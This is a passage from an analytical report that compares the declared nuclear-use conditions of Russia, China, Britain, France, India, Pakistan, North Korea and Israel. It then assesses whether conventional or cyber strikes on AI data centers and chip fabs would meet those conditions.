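The decree also leaves unclear which territory counts. Grajewski notes that it does not address the four Ukrainian provinces that Russia claimed to annex in 2022, although Moscow asserts elsewhere that they are Russian. Ivan Arreguín-Toft, editor of the website Russia Matters, argues in a collection of expert reactions republished by Harvard's Belfer Center that Russia alone decides what its sovereignty and territory include, so it could call failure to achieve its aims in Ukraine a critical threat. That follows from the wording, but *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine* (2024), from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, points out that Russia had not used nuclear weapons over Western missile strikes in the occupied territories, drone strikes deep inside Russia, or the loss of part of Kursk.

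"Sovereignty" is the more flexible of the two terms. Grajewski argues that Moscow now takes it to include regime stability, freedom from foreign political interference, economic autonomy and control over Russia's information space. She bases this on other official documents and on Russian political thought. The 2014 Military Doctrine treats "subversive information activities" as a threat to sovereignty, and a 2021 national security document gives the concept political, economic and informational dimensions. Andrey Kokoshin, a Russian strategist, uses "real sovereignty" to mean a state's ability to resist Western encroachment on its political, economic and military autonomy.

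Grajewski concludes that Russia can present even economic sanctions as a potential trigger. Russia could say this, but the conventional-aggression clause would not support it, because the clause requires "aggression" and "the employment of conventional weapons", and sanctions or hostile broadcasts involve neither. The broad idea of sovereignty matters once weapons have been used and officials have to judge how much harm they did. If a missile attack wrecked a large part of Russia's industry or its communications networks but took no territory, a Russian official who shared the view of sovereignty Grajewski describes could call that a critical threat. An official who thought of sovereignty as the government's legal authority over its territory probably could not.

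The clause also fits a cyberattack poorly, since the decree does not mention cyber operations and malicious code is not a conventional weapon in the ordinary sense. Even the 2020 wording, however, could cover an attack's effects on government. PISM's *Russian Policy on Nuclear Deterrence* (2020) read that decree to mean that Russia might use nuclear weapons if an external attack caused state functions to fail.

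Russia's 2020 doctrine extended nuclear cover to "allies" only against ballistic missiles and weapons of mass destruction, not against a purely conventional attack. The 2024 decree treats conventional aggression against Belarus the same way as conventional aggression against Russia, because Belarus is a fellow member of the Union State, the political and economic union of the two countries. It does not extend this to Russia's other allies. Dmitri Trenin, in comments by Krivolapov, Trenin and colleagues for the Russian International Affairs Council, wrote that aggression against Belarus, even with only conventional weapons, "presupposes a nuclear response". The decree allows such a response but does not require it. It also centralizes command over Russian nuclear weapons located abroad, which Grajewski takes to mean that Moscow alone would decide whether to use any weapons it has placed in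 Belarus.

### The massive-launch condition

The condition Putin added in 2024 covers attacks from the air and from space. Russia must have "reliable data", the launch or take-off must be "massive", and the weapons must cross the state border. The decree names strategic and tactical aircraft, cruise missiles, and "unmanned, hypersonic and other aerial vehicles". The condition doesn't require the weapons to be nuclear or to have hit anything, and it doesn't include the sovereignty test.

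The older condition on ballistic missiles is looser in some respects. It covers attacks on Russia's allies as well as on Russia, and it does not require a launch to be "massive" or to cross Russia's border, as the new condition does. A single short-range ballistic missile fired at Russian territory therefore meets the older condition. On the day Putin signed the decree, Ukraine fired American ATACMS ballistic missiles at a target in the Bryansk region.

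PISM thinks the literal reading is mistaken. Russian thinking about retaliating on warning of a missile launch has for years concerned a major attack on the country's nuclear arsenal and leadership, and PISM reads the massive-launch condition the same way. Grajewski likewise connects the condition to Putin's long-standing fear of a strike that kills Russia's leaders. Trenin reads it much more broadly, writing that an aerospace attack with massed missiles or drones would be ample grounds for a nuclear strike "regardless of their capabilities". Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, said that recent events could already have served as a pretext.

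The wording supports Trenin's reading, although the history supports PISM's. The restraint has to come from the word "massive", and Oleg Krivolapov, who took part in the same discussion, says Russia's leaders will decide according to circumstances how many weapons count as massive and which targets matter. This leaves much to their judgment, particularly with drones, because states can launch hundreds of cheap ones at targets unrelated to Russia's nuclear forces.

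### The critical-sites clause

The remaining clause on non-nuclear attack has changed least and is the hardest to interpret. The Foreign Ministry's English version of the 2024 doctrine refers to "actions by an adversary affecting elements of critically important state or military infrastructure" of Russia, "the disablement of which would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces".

English translations of this clause differ. The Russia Maritime Studies Institute's *Fundamentals of the State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2024), a translation from the US Naval War College, has "a strike by an adversary" on "vital governmental or military sites". The Belfer Center's comparison table has "attack", in identical wording for both years. In CNA's version of the 2020 text, disabling the sites "could lead to" disruption, where the Foreign Ministry has "would disrupt". These differences come from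 the translators, since the clause carried over from the 2020 decree to the 2024 one. The most important difference is in the word for the adversary's action. Here the Foreign Ministry and CNA are closer to the Russian, which uses *vozdeystvie*, a general word for acting on something. A drafter who meant only a strike would have written *udar*.

The verb is broad enough to cover many means of attack. Jamming a warning radar, cutting the cables to a command post or planting malicious code in a communications network would each affect a site, as a missile would. The attack need not kill anyone or threaten Russia's territory or existence. This is the only item on the list that plainly extends to cyberattack.

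The clause covers a narrow set of targets. A site must be "critically important", and its loss must also disrupt Russia's nuclear response. The obvious candidates are early-warning radars and satellites, command posts, the communications that carry launch orders, and perhaps the leadership's bunkers. An oil refinery, a bank's computers or a tank factory might be vital to the country and still fall outside the clause, because Russia could launch its missiles without them. A power station would qualify only if the nuclear forces depended on it and had no adequate backup. An attack on a site outside the clause might still meet the conventional-aggression test, but only if it did enough damage to critically threaten Russia's sovereignty or territory.

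The phrase about disruption describes the site and sets no minimum level of damage. Read literally, the clause covers a failed or minor attack on a qualifying radar but not the complete destruction of a civilian industry. It also leaves open who judges whether a site qualifies. Russia does not publish which facilities its nuclear forces rely on, and some of them probably also serve conventional forces or civilian users, so an attacker could hit one without knowing that it qualifies. Grajewski thinks the underlying fear is genuine, whatever the purpose of the rest of the decree. In her view, an attack on command systems or leaders could disrupt crisis management and lead to rapid escalation, and precision conventional weapons have made such an attack easier.

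The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review similarly lists attacks on nuclear forces, their command and control, and warning systems as examples of significant non-nuclear strategic attacks. The US list is not exhaustive, whereas the Russian clause covers only attacks on critical state or military sites whose loss would disrupt a response by Russia's nuclear forces.

### Who counts as the attacker

Paragraphs 9 to 11 of the 2024 decree deal with responsibility for an attack. Russia exercises nuclear deterrence toward states that lend their territory, airspace, waters or resources for aggression against it (paragraph 9). It treats aggression by one member of a coalition as aggression by all of them (paragraph 10), and aggression by a non-nuclear state "with the participation or support of a nuclear state" as a joint attack by both (paragraph 11).

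The joint-attack rule determines which states count as attackers. It is separate from the conditions for nuclear use in paragraph 19, although officials and commentators sometimes treat it as one of them. Russia must first judge that an attack amounts to aggression. If a nuclear state took part in the attack or supported it, both states then count as attackers. The attack must still meet one of the paragraph 19 conditions, such as involving a ballistic missile launch, a critical site or a critical threat. Savenko draws the same distinction and adds that judging a real case would take facts about both the other country's role and the scale of the threat.

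The rule lets Moscow accuse a nuclear state of attacking Russia when that state has supplied weapons that somebody else fired. Putin's drafters plainly had the United States and Ukraine in mind, and Mikhail Khodarenok, a Russian military commentator, said the paragraph "fully applies" to the American decision to allow deep strikes. Less obviously, the rule also affects non-nuclear states. Dmitry Stefanovich, an arms researcher in Moscow, says it removes "nuclear immunity" from those that attack Russia with a nuclear power's support. In 1995 Russia gave a negative security assurance to the non-nuclear members of the NPT, with an exception for an attack carried out "in association or alliance with a nuclear-weapon state". Grajewski notes that France, Britain and the United States made the same pledge that year. Liang and Mutalov show that the 2024 language closely mirrors the 1995 exception,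 so Russia was applying an old exception more aggressively.

The 2024 decree does not say whether "support" includes money, satellite images, targeting data or software, or whether the supporter has to know about the particular attack. The 1995 exception is somewhat more specific, referring to an attack "carried out or sustained" by a state in alliance with a nuclear power.

### Dangers are not conditions

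Paragraph 15 of the 2024 decree lists ten "military risks", up from six in 2020. The four additions are creating or expanding hostile alliances in a way that moves their infrastructure toward Russia's borders; attempting to isolate part of Russia's territory, including by blocking vital transport links; acting to destroy environmentally hazardous facilities, which could lead to "technogenic, ecological or social disasters"; and holding large military exercises near the border.

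These dangers might grow into threats of aggression, and nuclear deterrence is supposed to counter them. Pyotr Topychkanov, a Moscow specialist who took part in the discussion with Krivolapov and colleagues, says they are not in themselves a reason to use nuclear weapons. If they were, Russia would have grounds for a nuclear strike every time NATO held a large exercise in Poland. Krivolapov reads the reference to hazardous facilities as a warning against attacking nuclear and hydroelectric power plants, where a strike could cause mass casualties. Such a strike is on the list of dangers, but it becomes a condition for nuclear use only if it also meets one of the tests in paragraph 19.

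Russian officials do not carefully distinguish the dangers listed in paragraph 15 from the conditions for nuclear use in paragraph 19. In the autumn of 2026 the Foreign Ministry warned that Russia might use nuclear weapons if the West tried to blockade Kaliningrad, the Russian region between Poland and Lithuania that is cut off from the rest of the country. Isolating territory appears in paragraph 15 but not in paragraph 19, so the warning went beyond the decree unless Moscow meant a blockade that amounted to armed aggression and critically threatened its hold on the region. On October 1 Putin defended the statement as a reply to Western intimidation, according to Vedomosti's *Путин* (2026). He said a direct attack on Kaliningrad or other Russian territory would "inevitably and immediately" raise the question of using all of Russia's weapons, as Kommersant's *Путин допустил применение всего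 военного арсенала в случае нападения на Россию* reported. That is closer to the decree, although he left out the word "critical".

### Restatements in 2025 and 2026

Russia had not published an amendment to Decree No. 991 by late November 2026, when Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of the Security Council, cited it as the edition in force. One issue left unresolved in 2024 is the 2014 Military Doctrine, which also allows a nuclear response to conventional attack when the state's very existence is threatened. Simon Saradzhyan, who wrote the Belfer Center's comparison, noted that Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, had recently described the Military Doctrine as legally superior to the deterrence decree, so Moscow would have to update or replace it.

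Putin and his spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, have mostly stressed restraint. In an interview released in May 2025, Putin said there had been no need to use nuclear weapons in the war and that he hoped there would be none, according to Savenko. On the day of Putin's Kaliningrad remarks, Peskov said Russia did not intend to use nuclear weapons against European countries because this would contradict its doctrine, according to Ведомости's *Песков* (2026). Ryabkov has been more threatening, warning that encroachment on Russia's territorial integrity, even by non-nuclear states, could have the gravest consequences, according to Комсомольская правда's *В Кремле назвали главную задачу ядерного оружия* (2026).

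Medvedev's article in a Moscow journal of international law is the longest and oddest restatement. According to Ведомости's *Медведев* (2026), he lists the five conditions and argues that Ukraine and its Western backers have, formally, already created situations in which Russia allows for a nuclear strike, though there has been no direct necessity for one. He then claims that if the scenarios he describes came about, the head of state would be "not only entitled but obliged" to use nuclear weapons. The decree contains no such obligation, and the claim contradicts his own account of the war.

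TASS's *Medvedev cites grounds for Russia’s preemptive nuclear strike* also quotes him as writing that a massive non-nuclear attack from air and space that could cause "man-made, environmental, or social catastrophes" makes a preemptive nuclear strike a practical question. This combines two separate parts of the decree, taking the means of attack from the massive-launch condition and the catastrophes from the list of dangers. He adds that the decree in effect provides for preemption if the state's existence is threatened or Russia has suffered "unacceptable damage". But the 2024 decree replaced the existence test, and it uses "unacceptable damage" to describe what Russia must be able to inflict on others. Medvedev holds a senior post and his article deserves attention as a threat, but it is not a reliable guide to the decree, and he does not decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

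### How far did the threshold fall?

Few analysts deny that the 2024 doctrine lowers the declared threshold. *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* (Kimball, 2024) describes a wider range of contingencies for nuclear use, especially in response to non-nuclear threats. Yevgeny Buzhinsky, a retired Russian general, said Putin had lowered the threshold "quite significantly". Taranov (2024), in *Russia Updates Nuclear Doctrine, Lowering Threshold for Use of Nuclear Weapons*, thinks Putin did so deliberately, as part of a shift to "offensive" deterrence, in which Russia uses the fear of nuclear war to support its military advances and cut off outside help to its enemy. As evidence of a harder line, Taranov notes that the drafters removed the word "exclusively" from the sentence calling nuclear weapons a means of deterrence.

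Analysts disagree about whether Russia became more likely to use nuclear weapons. Matthew Bunn of Harvard called the decree "a signaling exercise" meant to scare Western publics out of supporting Ukraine, and judged that the short-term probability of nuclear use had not risen. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists found the text so broad that Moscow might as well have published one page allowing the president to use nuclear weapons whenever he thought it necessary. Grajewski also sees the decree's main value to Moscow as influencing its adversaries' calculations, and thinks Putin would probably not consult its clauses in a real crisis. The timing supports their view, since Putin signed the decree within days of reports that Washington had approved deep strikes with ATACMS. But he had announced most of the changes two months earlier, after what he said was a year of work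 by specialists from several ministries, so the missile decision could explain when he signed the decree but little of its content.

There is also some evidence that Russia's real threshold was already lower than the one it published in 2020. Grajewski cites a Russian Security Council source who said that the secret policy of 2010 made the threatened loss of sovereignty and territorial integrity the primary condition for nuclear use. Saradzhyan points to Russian war games that had for years included nuclear responses to threats to territory, and to reports that Putin considered using nuclear weapons against the Ukrainian counteroffensive of late 2022, which the published conditions did not provide for. This evidence is inconclusive because it rests on an unnamed official and on leaked or secondhand accounts. If it is right, the 2024 decree brought declared policy closer to existing plans,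 and Russia's readiness to use nuclear weapons may have changed very little.

Several Russian experts accept that the decree lowered the nuclear threshold but argue that it is still stabilizing. Krivolapov, who develops this argument most fully, says that by setting out its conditions in detail, Moscow tells adversaries that it will not use nuclear weapons except in response to the listed forms of aggression. An adversary who believes this has less reason to fear an imminent Russian strike and to act rashly to forestall one. Kozyulin agrees that clearer red lines remove some uncertainty, though he warns that there are now "no free rungs left" on the ladder of escalation. Stefanovich, however, thinks that lowering the threshold is unlikely to do good in itself.

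Krivolapov's argument would be strong if the list limited when Russia could use nuclear weapons. But the decree does not define "critical", "massive" or "support", and paragraph 16 makes uncertainty about the scale, time and place of nuclear use a principle of Russian deterrence. If the reports about 2022 are accurate, Putin has already considered nuclear use outside the published conditions. Medvedev believes that Russia's opponents have met those conditions and that Russia was right not to act. The decree shows adversaries which kinds of attack Moscow most wants to prevent, but not how much damage Putin would tolerate before ordering a nuclear strike.

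## What do China and the other nuclear-armed states say?

China, the state most often named as America's rival in AI, has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, a policy it announced on the day of its first nuclear test in 1964. It publishes no list of conditions for nuclear use like Russia's. The latest official statement of its policy is in the November 2025 white paper from China's State Council Information Office. *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control* (Rust, 2025) notes that this was China's first white paper on arms control since 2005. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) calls the white paper the most definitive statement of Chinese nuclear policy in some 20 years.

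The section on nuclear policy adds no exceptions to the pledge and gives the forces one task, to deter other countries from using or threatening to use nuclear weapons against China. That amounts to a sole-purpose declaration, though Beijing doesn't use the term. The wording is stable. China's 2019 defense white paper, excerpted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026), has the same pledge and purpose, and the Federation of American Scientists' *New Chinese White Paper Subtly Criticizes Trump’s Approach to Arms Control* (2019) found that the white paper's nuclear passages largely repeated those of 2015.

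Two phrases in the 2025 paper are loosely worded, but neither withdraws the no-first-use pledge. The paper says China will "resolutely counter any acts that threaten or undermine its core interests", but that sentence comes at the end of a complaint about missile defense and names no means. The government also describes its general defense policy as "striking only after being attacked", without specifying the kind of attack. The paper says China is improving its early warning and rapid response, but does not say whether a launch on warning, before any enemy warhead has exploded, would count as first use.

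Beijing also has a diplomatic reason to keep its no-first-use pledge free of exceptions. In 1994 it proposed a treaty on mutual no first use to the other four nuclear-weapon states under the NPT and exchanged such a pledge with Russia. In July 2024 it again called for a treaty or a political statement. A published exception for conventional attack would undercut that campaign, because every other government could ask for one too.

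### Would China make an exception?

An enemy could destroy China's silos, mobile launchers or command posts with accurate conventional missiles. If China strictly kept its no-first-use pledge, it would have to accept the loss of its deterrent rather than respond with nuclear weapons.

Some in China have said openly that its no-first-use pledge would not hold under conventional attack. Shen Dingli, a nuclear specialist at Fudan University in Shanghai, argued in 2005 that if China's conventional forces had been devastated and Taiwan was declaring independence, it was inconceivable that Beijing would let precision weapons destroy its nuclear arsenal without using it. That July, Zhu Chenghu, a general at China's National Defense University, told foreign journalists that China would have to respond with nuclear weapons if the Americans aimed missiles and guided munitions at its territory. He counted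 Chinese warships and aircraft as territory. The Foreign Ministry said that he was speaking for himself.

A more important source is *The Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, a textbook that the Chinese missile force produced for internal use in 2004. It discusses lowering the threshold for nuclear coercion against a stronger enemy. The circumstances include threats of conventional attack on nuclear power stations, large dams, the capital or other major cities, or a conventional war going so badly that the country's survival is in doubt. This goes well beyond protecting nuclear forces and would cover a good deal of civilian infrastructure.

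The meaning of "lowering the threshold" is disputed. Gregory Kulacki, then the China analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, read the passage as describing signals, such as visible launch preparations, intended to stop the bombing. On his reading, the missile force would threaten but would not fire first. Threatening is different from firing first, but the threat would work only on an enemy who thought China might break its pledge, so the textbook implies that some doubt about the pledge is useful.

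Doubts about China's no-first-use pledge grew in 2013, when its defense white paper omitted the usual sentence on the policy. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment asked in the *New York Times* whether the policy was changing. Yao Yunzhu, a general at the Academy of Military Science, replied that it was not and that the paper just had a new format. She acknowledged that some Chinese critics wanted to reconsider the pledge, partly because American conventional weapons might one day destroy China's nuclear arsenal and make the pledge redundant. The sentence returned in the next white paper, in 2015.

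Foreign analysts have since disagreed over how much weight to give this debate. Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel, who studied Chinese strategic writings for a 2015 article in *International Security*, concluded that China was unlikely to abandon its strategy of retaliation but was allowing limited ambiguity over how no first use applies. The Pentagon went further in its 2024 report to Congress on Chinese military power. It judged that China's strategy probably includes considering a nuclear strike after a non-nuclear attack that threatened the viability of its nuclear forces or their command and control, or that came close to the strategic effects of a nuclear strike. It published no Chinese source for this judgment. The last category resembles the American idea of a non-nuclear strategic attack, so the Pentagon may have been partly attributing its own concepts to China.

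The case for an exception covering nuclear forces is fairly strong, mostly because the incentive is obvious. That incentive has probably weakened, though, because a larger force is harder to disarm by conventional means. In 2005 China had a few dozen missiles able to reach the continental United States. It now has around 600 warheads and is likely to have more than double that by 2035, according to the UK government's August 2026 booklet *The UK's nuclear deterrent*. The case for an exception covering dams, cities or industry depends on one twenty-year-old textbook and an American assessment, and nothing the Chinese government has said in its own name supports it.

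### Britain and the "comparable impact" reservation

Britain's declaratory policy is close to that of the United States. The UK government's *Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy 2021* states that the UK would consider using nuclear weapons "only in extreme circumstances of self-defence", including the defense of NATO allies, and would remain "deliberately ambiguous" about when, how and at what scale it would use them. This wording does not limit nuclear use to responding to a nuclear attack.

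The weapons' declared purpose, to "preserve peace, prevent coercion and deter aggression", is very broad. But the government sizes the force against "the full range of state nuclear threats", and says in its 2026 booklet that the weapons deter extreme acts "that cannot be countered by other means". An adversary might take some comfort from that last phrase, since damage to a power grid or a factory can often be answered by other means. However, the phrase is a description in a guide for members of Parliament and hardly a binding test.

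The 2021 review attracted attention for a change to the reservation attached to Britain's promise not to use or threaten nuclear weapons against any non-nuclear member of the NPT that is not in material breach of its obligations. The government reserved the right to review this promise if the future threat of weapons of mass destruction, "or emerging technologies that could have a comparable impact", makes that necessary. In 2015 it had made the same reservation only for weapons of mass destruction, such as chemical and biological ones. The 2021 review did not list the emerging technologies.

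This reservation qualifies a promise Britain made to non-nuclear states. It changes nothing for Russia, China and North Korea, which the promise never covered. It matters more for non-nuclear states, but the government has only reserved the right to *review* the promise. Until it does so, the promise still covers a non-nuclear state that has carried out a devastating cyberattack. Some British press reports misread the reservation as meaning that Britain might answer a cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

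The reservation was still in place in March 2025. The UK government's *Draft national report pursuant to actions 20 and 21* (2025), circulated to NPT members ahead of their 2026 conference, repeats the sentence word for word. The August 2026 booklet mentions neither the assurance nor the reservation, but it describes itself as a summary guide and not a comprehensive statement of policy, so the omission is weak evidence of a change. It would also be odd for a government to withdraw a promise to most of the world's states without announcing it. The reservation very probably stands. The United States dropped its own version in 2022, so the UK's promise is now the more conditional of the two.

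### France's undefined vital interests

The June 2026 edition of the French Ministry of Armed Forces' *La dissuasion nucléaire française* says the latest presidential speech is the only authoritative reference on French nuclear doctrine. Emmanuel Macron gave that speech on March 2, 2026, at Île Longue, the Brittany base of France's missile submarines.

In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion* (2026), Macron said that nuclear weapons exist to dissuade any state from attacking France's vital interests. "We have never stated them precisely," he said of those interests, adding that this was deliberate and that France's red lines could not be legible. The interests include French territory, overseas territories among them, but extend beyond the national borders. Chatham House's *Macron’s nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) describes the speech as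 a clarification, not a revolution in doctrine, and traces the ambiguity about vital interests to de Gaulle.

His predecessors had been a little more forthcoming. François Hollande referred to sovereignty, territory and population in his 2015 speech at Istres, according to a record of the Assemblée nationale's defense committee. Jacques Chirac, speaking at Île Longue in 2006, put the same three at the heart of France's vital interests, but he also mentioned the country's "strategic supplies" among other interests that it might be right to protect. He probably meant oil and gas, but the phrase shows how far a French president can stretch the concept of vital interests without departing from doctrine. One could argue today that "strategic supplies" include advanced chips.

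According to the ministry's brochure, deterrence protects France against aggression by a state, or the threat of it, "wherever it comes from and whatever its form". A cyberattack or a conventional missile strike would therefore be covered if it reached vital interests, but an attack by a terrorist group would not, because the aggressor must be a state. France would use nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances of self-defense. It also gives a negative security assurance to more than a hundred non-nuclear states that respect their non-proliferation obligations.

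Macron seems to expect that much conventional violence would stay below the nuclear threshold. He pointed out that salvos of missiles had recently fallen on nuclear-armed states and that Europe might one day be in a similar position. He proposed early warning, wider air defense and conventional long-range strike weapons to handle such a situation before it crossed the nuclear threshold. The ministry explains that strong conventional forces raise the level at which an attack would engage vital interests, and prevent an enemy from getting around nuclear deterrence "from below". France would have little reason to buy these systems if it regarded every barrage on its soil as an attack on its vital interests.

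Macron ruled out any graduated nuclear response. French doctrine instead provides for a single nuclear warning, which France could not repeat, to signal that the conflict has changed in nature and give an adversary a last chance to stop. The ministry says the warning is meant for an adversary that attacks France after misjudging its vital interests. An awkward consequence of keeping those interests ambiguous is that an attacker could discover that a target was vital only when the warning arrived.

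In 2026 France introduced "forward deterrence", under which it may deploy nuclear-capable aircraft on allied territory and invite allies to its exercises. Macron refused to share the decision to use nuclear weapons or the definition of vital interests. He also refused to give a formal guarantee, because a rigid one would lower the nuclear threshold. But he asked whether the survival of France's closest partners could be at stake without affecting its own vital interests. The ministry says this European dimension is not limited to the countries taking part in forward deterrence. A grave attack on infrastructure in Germany or Poland could therefore, in principle, affect French vital interests.

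### India and Pakistan

India's cabinet committee on security published the country's nuclear doctrine on January 4, 2003. India will use nuclear weapons only "in retaliation against a nuclear attack on Indian territory or on Indian forces anywhere", and will not use them against non-nuclear states. The next point, which begins with "However", keeps the option of nuclear retaliation after a major biological or chemical attack on India or on its forces anywhere. Because this exception follows both promises, it qualifies both, so even a non-nuclear state that launched a major nerve gas attack on Indian troops could face nuclear retaliation.

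India's exception depends on the kind of weapon, not the amount of damage. It would not cover a conventional or cyber attack that ruined India's largest ports, but it might cover a major chemical attack on an Indian brigade abroad. As written, India's policy rules out a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on infrastructure almost as firmly as China's does.

Current and former Indian officials have been less firm about no first use than the 2003 statement, which the government has not amended. In August 2019 Rajnath Singh, the defense minister, said that India's policy was no first use "till today" and that what happened in future would depend on circumstances. Shivshankar Menon, a former national security adviser, wrote in 2016 of a gray area over first use against another nuclear-armed state, but his example was an enemy about to launch nuclear weapons. Neither man suggested that a conventional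 attack on the economy might be a reason for first use.

Pakistan refuses to promise no first use, since its weapons are meant to offset India's larger conventional forces. It has published no full doctrine either. The nearest thing to one is a set of conditions that General Khalid Kidwai, then head of the Strategic Plans Division, which manages the arsenal, gave to two Italian physicists, Paolo Cotta-Ramusino and Maurizio Martellini. They published his account in early 2002. Pakistan's weapons were aimed solely at India, he said, and if deterrence failed, Pakistan would use them if India

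- conquered a large part of Pakistan's territory,
- destroyed a large part of its land or air forces,
- strangled it economically, or
- destabilized it politically or created large-scale internal subversion.

The third condition is the most relevant to infrastructure. The Italian report's examples were a naval blockade and cutting off the waters of the Indus, on which Pakistan's farming depends. Neither requires India to fire at anything. By the same logic, a bombing campaign against ports, refineries and power stations could qualify if it brought the economy close to collapse, but the loss of a single plant could not. Kidwai gave no measure for any of the four conditions, and "a large part" is as vague as anything in the American texts.

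It is unclear how official these conditions are, because they come from an interview more than two decades old rather than a formal decree. Still, Kidwai ran the division until 2013, then advised the government, and has never withdrawn them. Economic pressure has also remained prominent in Pakistan's public warnings. When India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty in April 2025, Pakistan's National Security Committee said it would regard any attempt to stop or divert its water as an act of war, to which it would respond "across the complete spectrum of National Power". The committee did not mention nuclear weapons, but the phrase implicitly includes them.

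### North Korea and Israel

North Korea has the most permissive written policy of any nuclear-armed state. On September 8, 2022, its parliament passed a law that lists five cases in which the country may use nuclear weapons. The third is "a fatal military attack against important strategic objects of the state". The law doesn't define strategic objects or require the attack to be nuclear. The clause also applies when Pyongyang judges that such an attack is drawing near.

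Other clauses are nearly as broad. One covers nuclear or non-nuclear attacks on the leadership or on the command of the nuclear forces, and another allows nuclear use to prevent a war from expanding and to take the initiative in it. If an attack endangers the command system, the law orders a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately". The last clause covers any catastrophic crisis for the state's existence and its people's safety that leaves no alternative. The clause on strategic objects may therefore add little in law, but it signals to American and South Korean planners that a limited conventional strike on a reactor or a missile factory, for example, could bring a nuclear reply. Only the word "fatal" could restrain the clause, though "military attack" would seem to leave out most cyber operations.

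Under the law, North Korea also promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states unless they join a nuclear-armed state in aggression against it. This offers little reassurance to South Korea and Japan, which are both American allies.

Israel has no declared policy because it does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons. Since the 1960s its leaders have said only that Israel will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to the Middle East, and they have never explained what "introduce" means. They occasionally hint at more, as when Benjamin Netanyahu said at the Dimona nuclear site in 2018 that those who threatened to wipe Israel out put themselves in similar danger. When a junior minister, Amihai Eliyahu, suggested in November 2023 that a nuclear strike on Gaza was an option, Netanyahu disowned the remark and suspended him from cabinet meetings. Outsiders generally assume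 that Israel would use the weapons only as a last resort against the state's destruction. That is a reasonable guess, but no Israeli text commits the government to it or rules out other uses.

### Which texts leave room for a nuclear response?

The table applies the literal wording of each text to a conventional or cyber attack on civilian infrastructure. It omits the American and Russian texts, which both leave open a nuclear response if the attack is severe enough.

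| State | Text | Nuclear response to such an attack |
|---|---|---|
| China | White paper, 2025 | Excluded; analysts dispute whether the pledge would hold, mainly for attacks on nuclear forces |
| United Kingdom | Integrated Review, 2021 | Possible in "extreme circumstances of self-defence"; excluded against compliant non-nuclear NPT members unless London changes its assurance |
| France | Presidential speech, 2026 | Possible if a state attacks vital interests, which France does not define |
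| India | Cabinet statement, 2003 | Excluded; the only exception is for chemical and biological weapons |
| Pakistan | Kidwai's conditions, 2002 (not a formal doctrine) | Possible if India causes economic strangulation |
| North Korea | Nuclear forces law, 2022 | Possible for a "fatal military attack" on "important strategic objects" |
| Israel | None | Neither allowed nor excluded |

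## Would a strike on data centers or chip fabs meet the declared conditions?

A strike on a single data center would clearly meet a published condition in only a few cases, mainly if the site also served nuclear command or the attacker fired a ballistic missile at Russia. For most other attacks on AI infrastructure, the American, Russian and North Korean texts leave the judgment to leaders. China's pledge rules out a nuclear response.

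None of these four states' published conditions mentions data centers, chip fabs or AI. When their governments discuss AI in nuclear policy, they usually address who controls the weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear use, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of those decisions. Any claim that a state has put its data centers under nuclear protection therefore depends on how one reads general words such as "infrastructure" and "strategic", and on how much the state would lose in a strike.

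### How grave would the loss be?

Elon Musk's SpaceXAI owns the largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. The research institute Epoch AI estimates from satellite images and permits that the site's computing hardware has a power capacity of 1,246 megawatts and the computing capacity of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 processors. The ranking changes quickly. In early November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still listed Colossus 2 second, behind the campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic.

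Colossus 2 has about 8 percent of the power capacity of the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the tracker covered only about 44 percent of the world's AI compute in September, so Colossus 2's share of the world total is probably 3 or 4 percent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute installed since 2022 is in the United States, which would give Colossus 2 roughly 5 percent of the American total. By the same rough arithmetic, the five largest campuses, all American, hold about a sixth of the country's compute.

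China has about 10 percent of the world's AI compute, in smaller sites. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's Zhangbei campus had the equivalent of about 130,000 H100s in January 2026. China probably had around two million in total at the end of 2025, since Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled into the country was roughly a third of its compute. Zhangbei therefore had about 6 percent of national capacity, much the same share as one big campus has in the United States. That share could rise. TechNode (2026) reported that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei processors at a site in Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek plans to use them to answer users' requests and has no current plans to train models on them, so an attack there would interrupt a service more than a training run.

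Replacing a campus takes much less time than replacing a leading fab. The largest campuses go from empty land to operation in under two years. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) found that buildings at a Chinese site took about two years from the start of shell construction to nearly full capacity. That site cost an estimated $6.4 billion for 170 megawatts. At the same price per megawatt, a campus the size of Colossus 2 would cost about $47 billion.

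The loss would look smaller to the country than to the owner. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), world AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and at that pace the industry adds 3 or 4 percent in less than two weeks. The damage could be severe for the company using the campus, because developers seldom spread one training run over several campuses. A campus would be harder for China to replace than for the United States. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and American export controls limit what China can buy.

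Chip production is far more concentrated than data centers are. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI, and most of its advanced fabs are in Taiwan. Its first Arizona fab, announced in May 2020, reached volume production only at the end of 2024, even with the company's Taiwanese plants and engineers available to support it. Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States, so an attack on Taiwan's fabs would greatly harm China too.

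A finished data center usually has a few hundred workers at most. A campus still under construction may have thousands, so a daytime strike there could kill many more people. Fabs also employ thousands of people.

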